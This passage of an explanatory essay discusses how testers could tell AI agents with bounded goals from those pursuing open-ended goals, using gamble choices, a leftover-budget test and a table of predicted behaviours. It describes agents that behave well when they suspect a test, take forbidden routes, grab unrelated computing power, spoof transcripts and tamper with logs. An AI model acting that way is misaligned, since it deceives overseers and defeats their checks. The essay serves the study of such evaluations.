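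A model that had no use for more than $12 million would show a different pattern. It would value the largest gamble at ½ × 5 + ½ × 12 = 8.5 million, and so would also give up 15 per cent, but it would be risk-neutral about every gamble with a top prize below $12 million. Opus 5 was already cautious at $10 and became gradually more cautious as the stakes rose, which looks more like a curved utility function than a ceiling on useful money. The choices were hypothetical, though, and the models may have been imitating the way people answer such questions.

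Models also behaved as if they had a level to reach when the question supplied one. If a bad result would close a bridge or lead the authorities to seize a bank, some models treated avoiding it as a fixed rule, however the researchers worded the question. This is closer to satisficing, but the level came from the scenario, not the model.

The researchers could test for satiation more directly by raising the gamble's top prize from 20 points to 200 and then to 2,000, just as varying the offer would distinguish the two cautious contractors. Even then, an agent's answers about play money may not predict what it does with real tools, as Mikaelson and colleagues cautioned.

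### Tests that could tell the goals apart

A better test would be to observe what an agent does after it has finished. Suppose a developer gives an agent $100 to complete a task, and the agent finishes after spending $40. The buyer accepts the work, but the agent keeps running and still has $60 and all its tools. An agent that wanted only the accepted result has no use for the remaining money. The table compares this agent with one like the broomstick, which wants to be certain of its result, and one that wants as much as possible of something.

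| What the tester does after the work is finished | Wants one accepted result | Wants to be certain of it | Wants as much as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes acceptance final and leaves $60 in the account | Leaves the money alone | May check that acceptance really is final | Uses the money for its goal |
| Says that the buyer may reverse the acceptance within a week | May stay ready to fix faults | Keeps checking and guarding the work | Protects the result if that helps its goal |
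| Offers computing power with no connection to the task | Ignores it | Takes it if it could help guard the result | Takes it |

The developer needs a separate test, during the task, of whether the agent respects limits on means, because an agent with a bounded goal might well take a forbidden route and then leave the $60 alone. In a sealed simulation, the developer could make the permitted route slow and leave a forbidden one open.

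The test only works if the agent could do something with the leftover money. Many AI systems stop because the software running them stops prompting them for the next action, so their stopping isn't evidence about their goals. The tester would have to keep prompting the agent without hinting that more work would be welcome, since otherwise an agent that carried on might just be following instructions. Varying the sums, the tasks and the length of the wait would also help, because the agent may have learned in training to end a session at a particular point.

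An agent might also behave well because it suspects a test. Suppose 90 per cent of agents with bounded goals would leave the $60 alone, compared with 30 per cent of agents with open goals. Leaving it alone would then be evidence for a bounded goal, with a ratio of 90/30, or 3. If the open-goal agents recognised the test half the time and always behaved well when they did, 65 per cent of them would leave the money alone, and the ratio would fall to about 1.4. Spending the money would still be fairly strong evidence of an open goal, with a ratio of 35/10, or 3.5, so a test like this is better at detecting open goals than at confirming bounded ones.

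METR has urged AI companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them, according to The Decoder. The Hugging Face investigators could read the agents' reasoning. But noze reported that 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, and the agents had also tried to tamper with logs. Levine added that newer models are increasingly able to reason without writing anything down. Testers would therefore do better to rely on records the agent can't reach, such as the bank's statement for the account with the $60.
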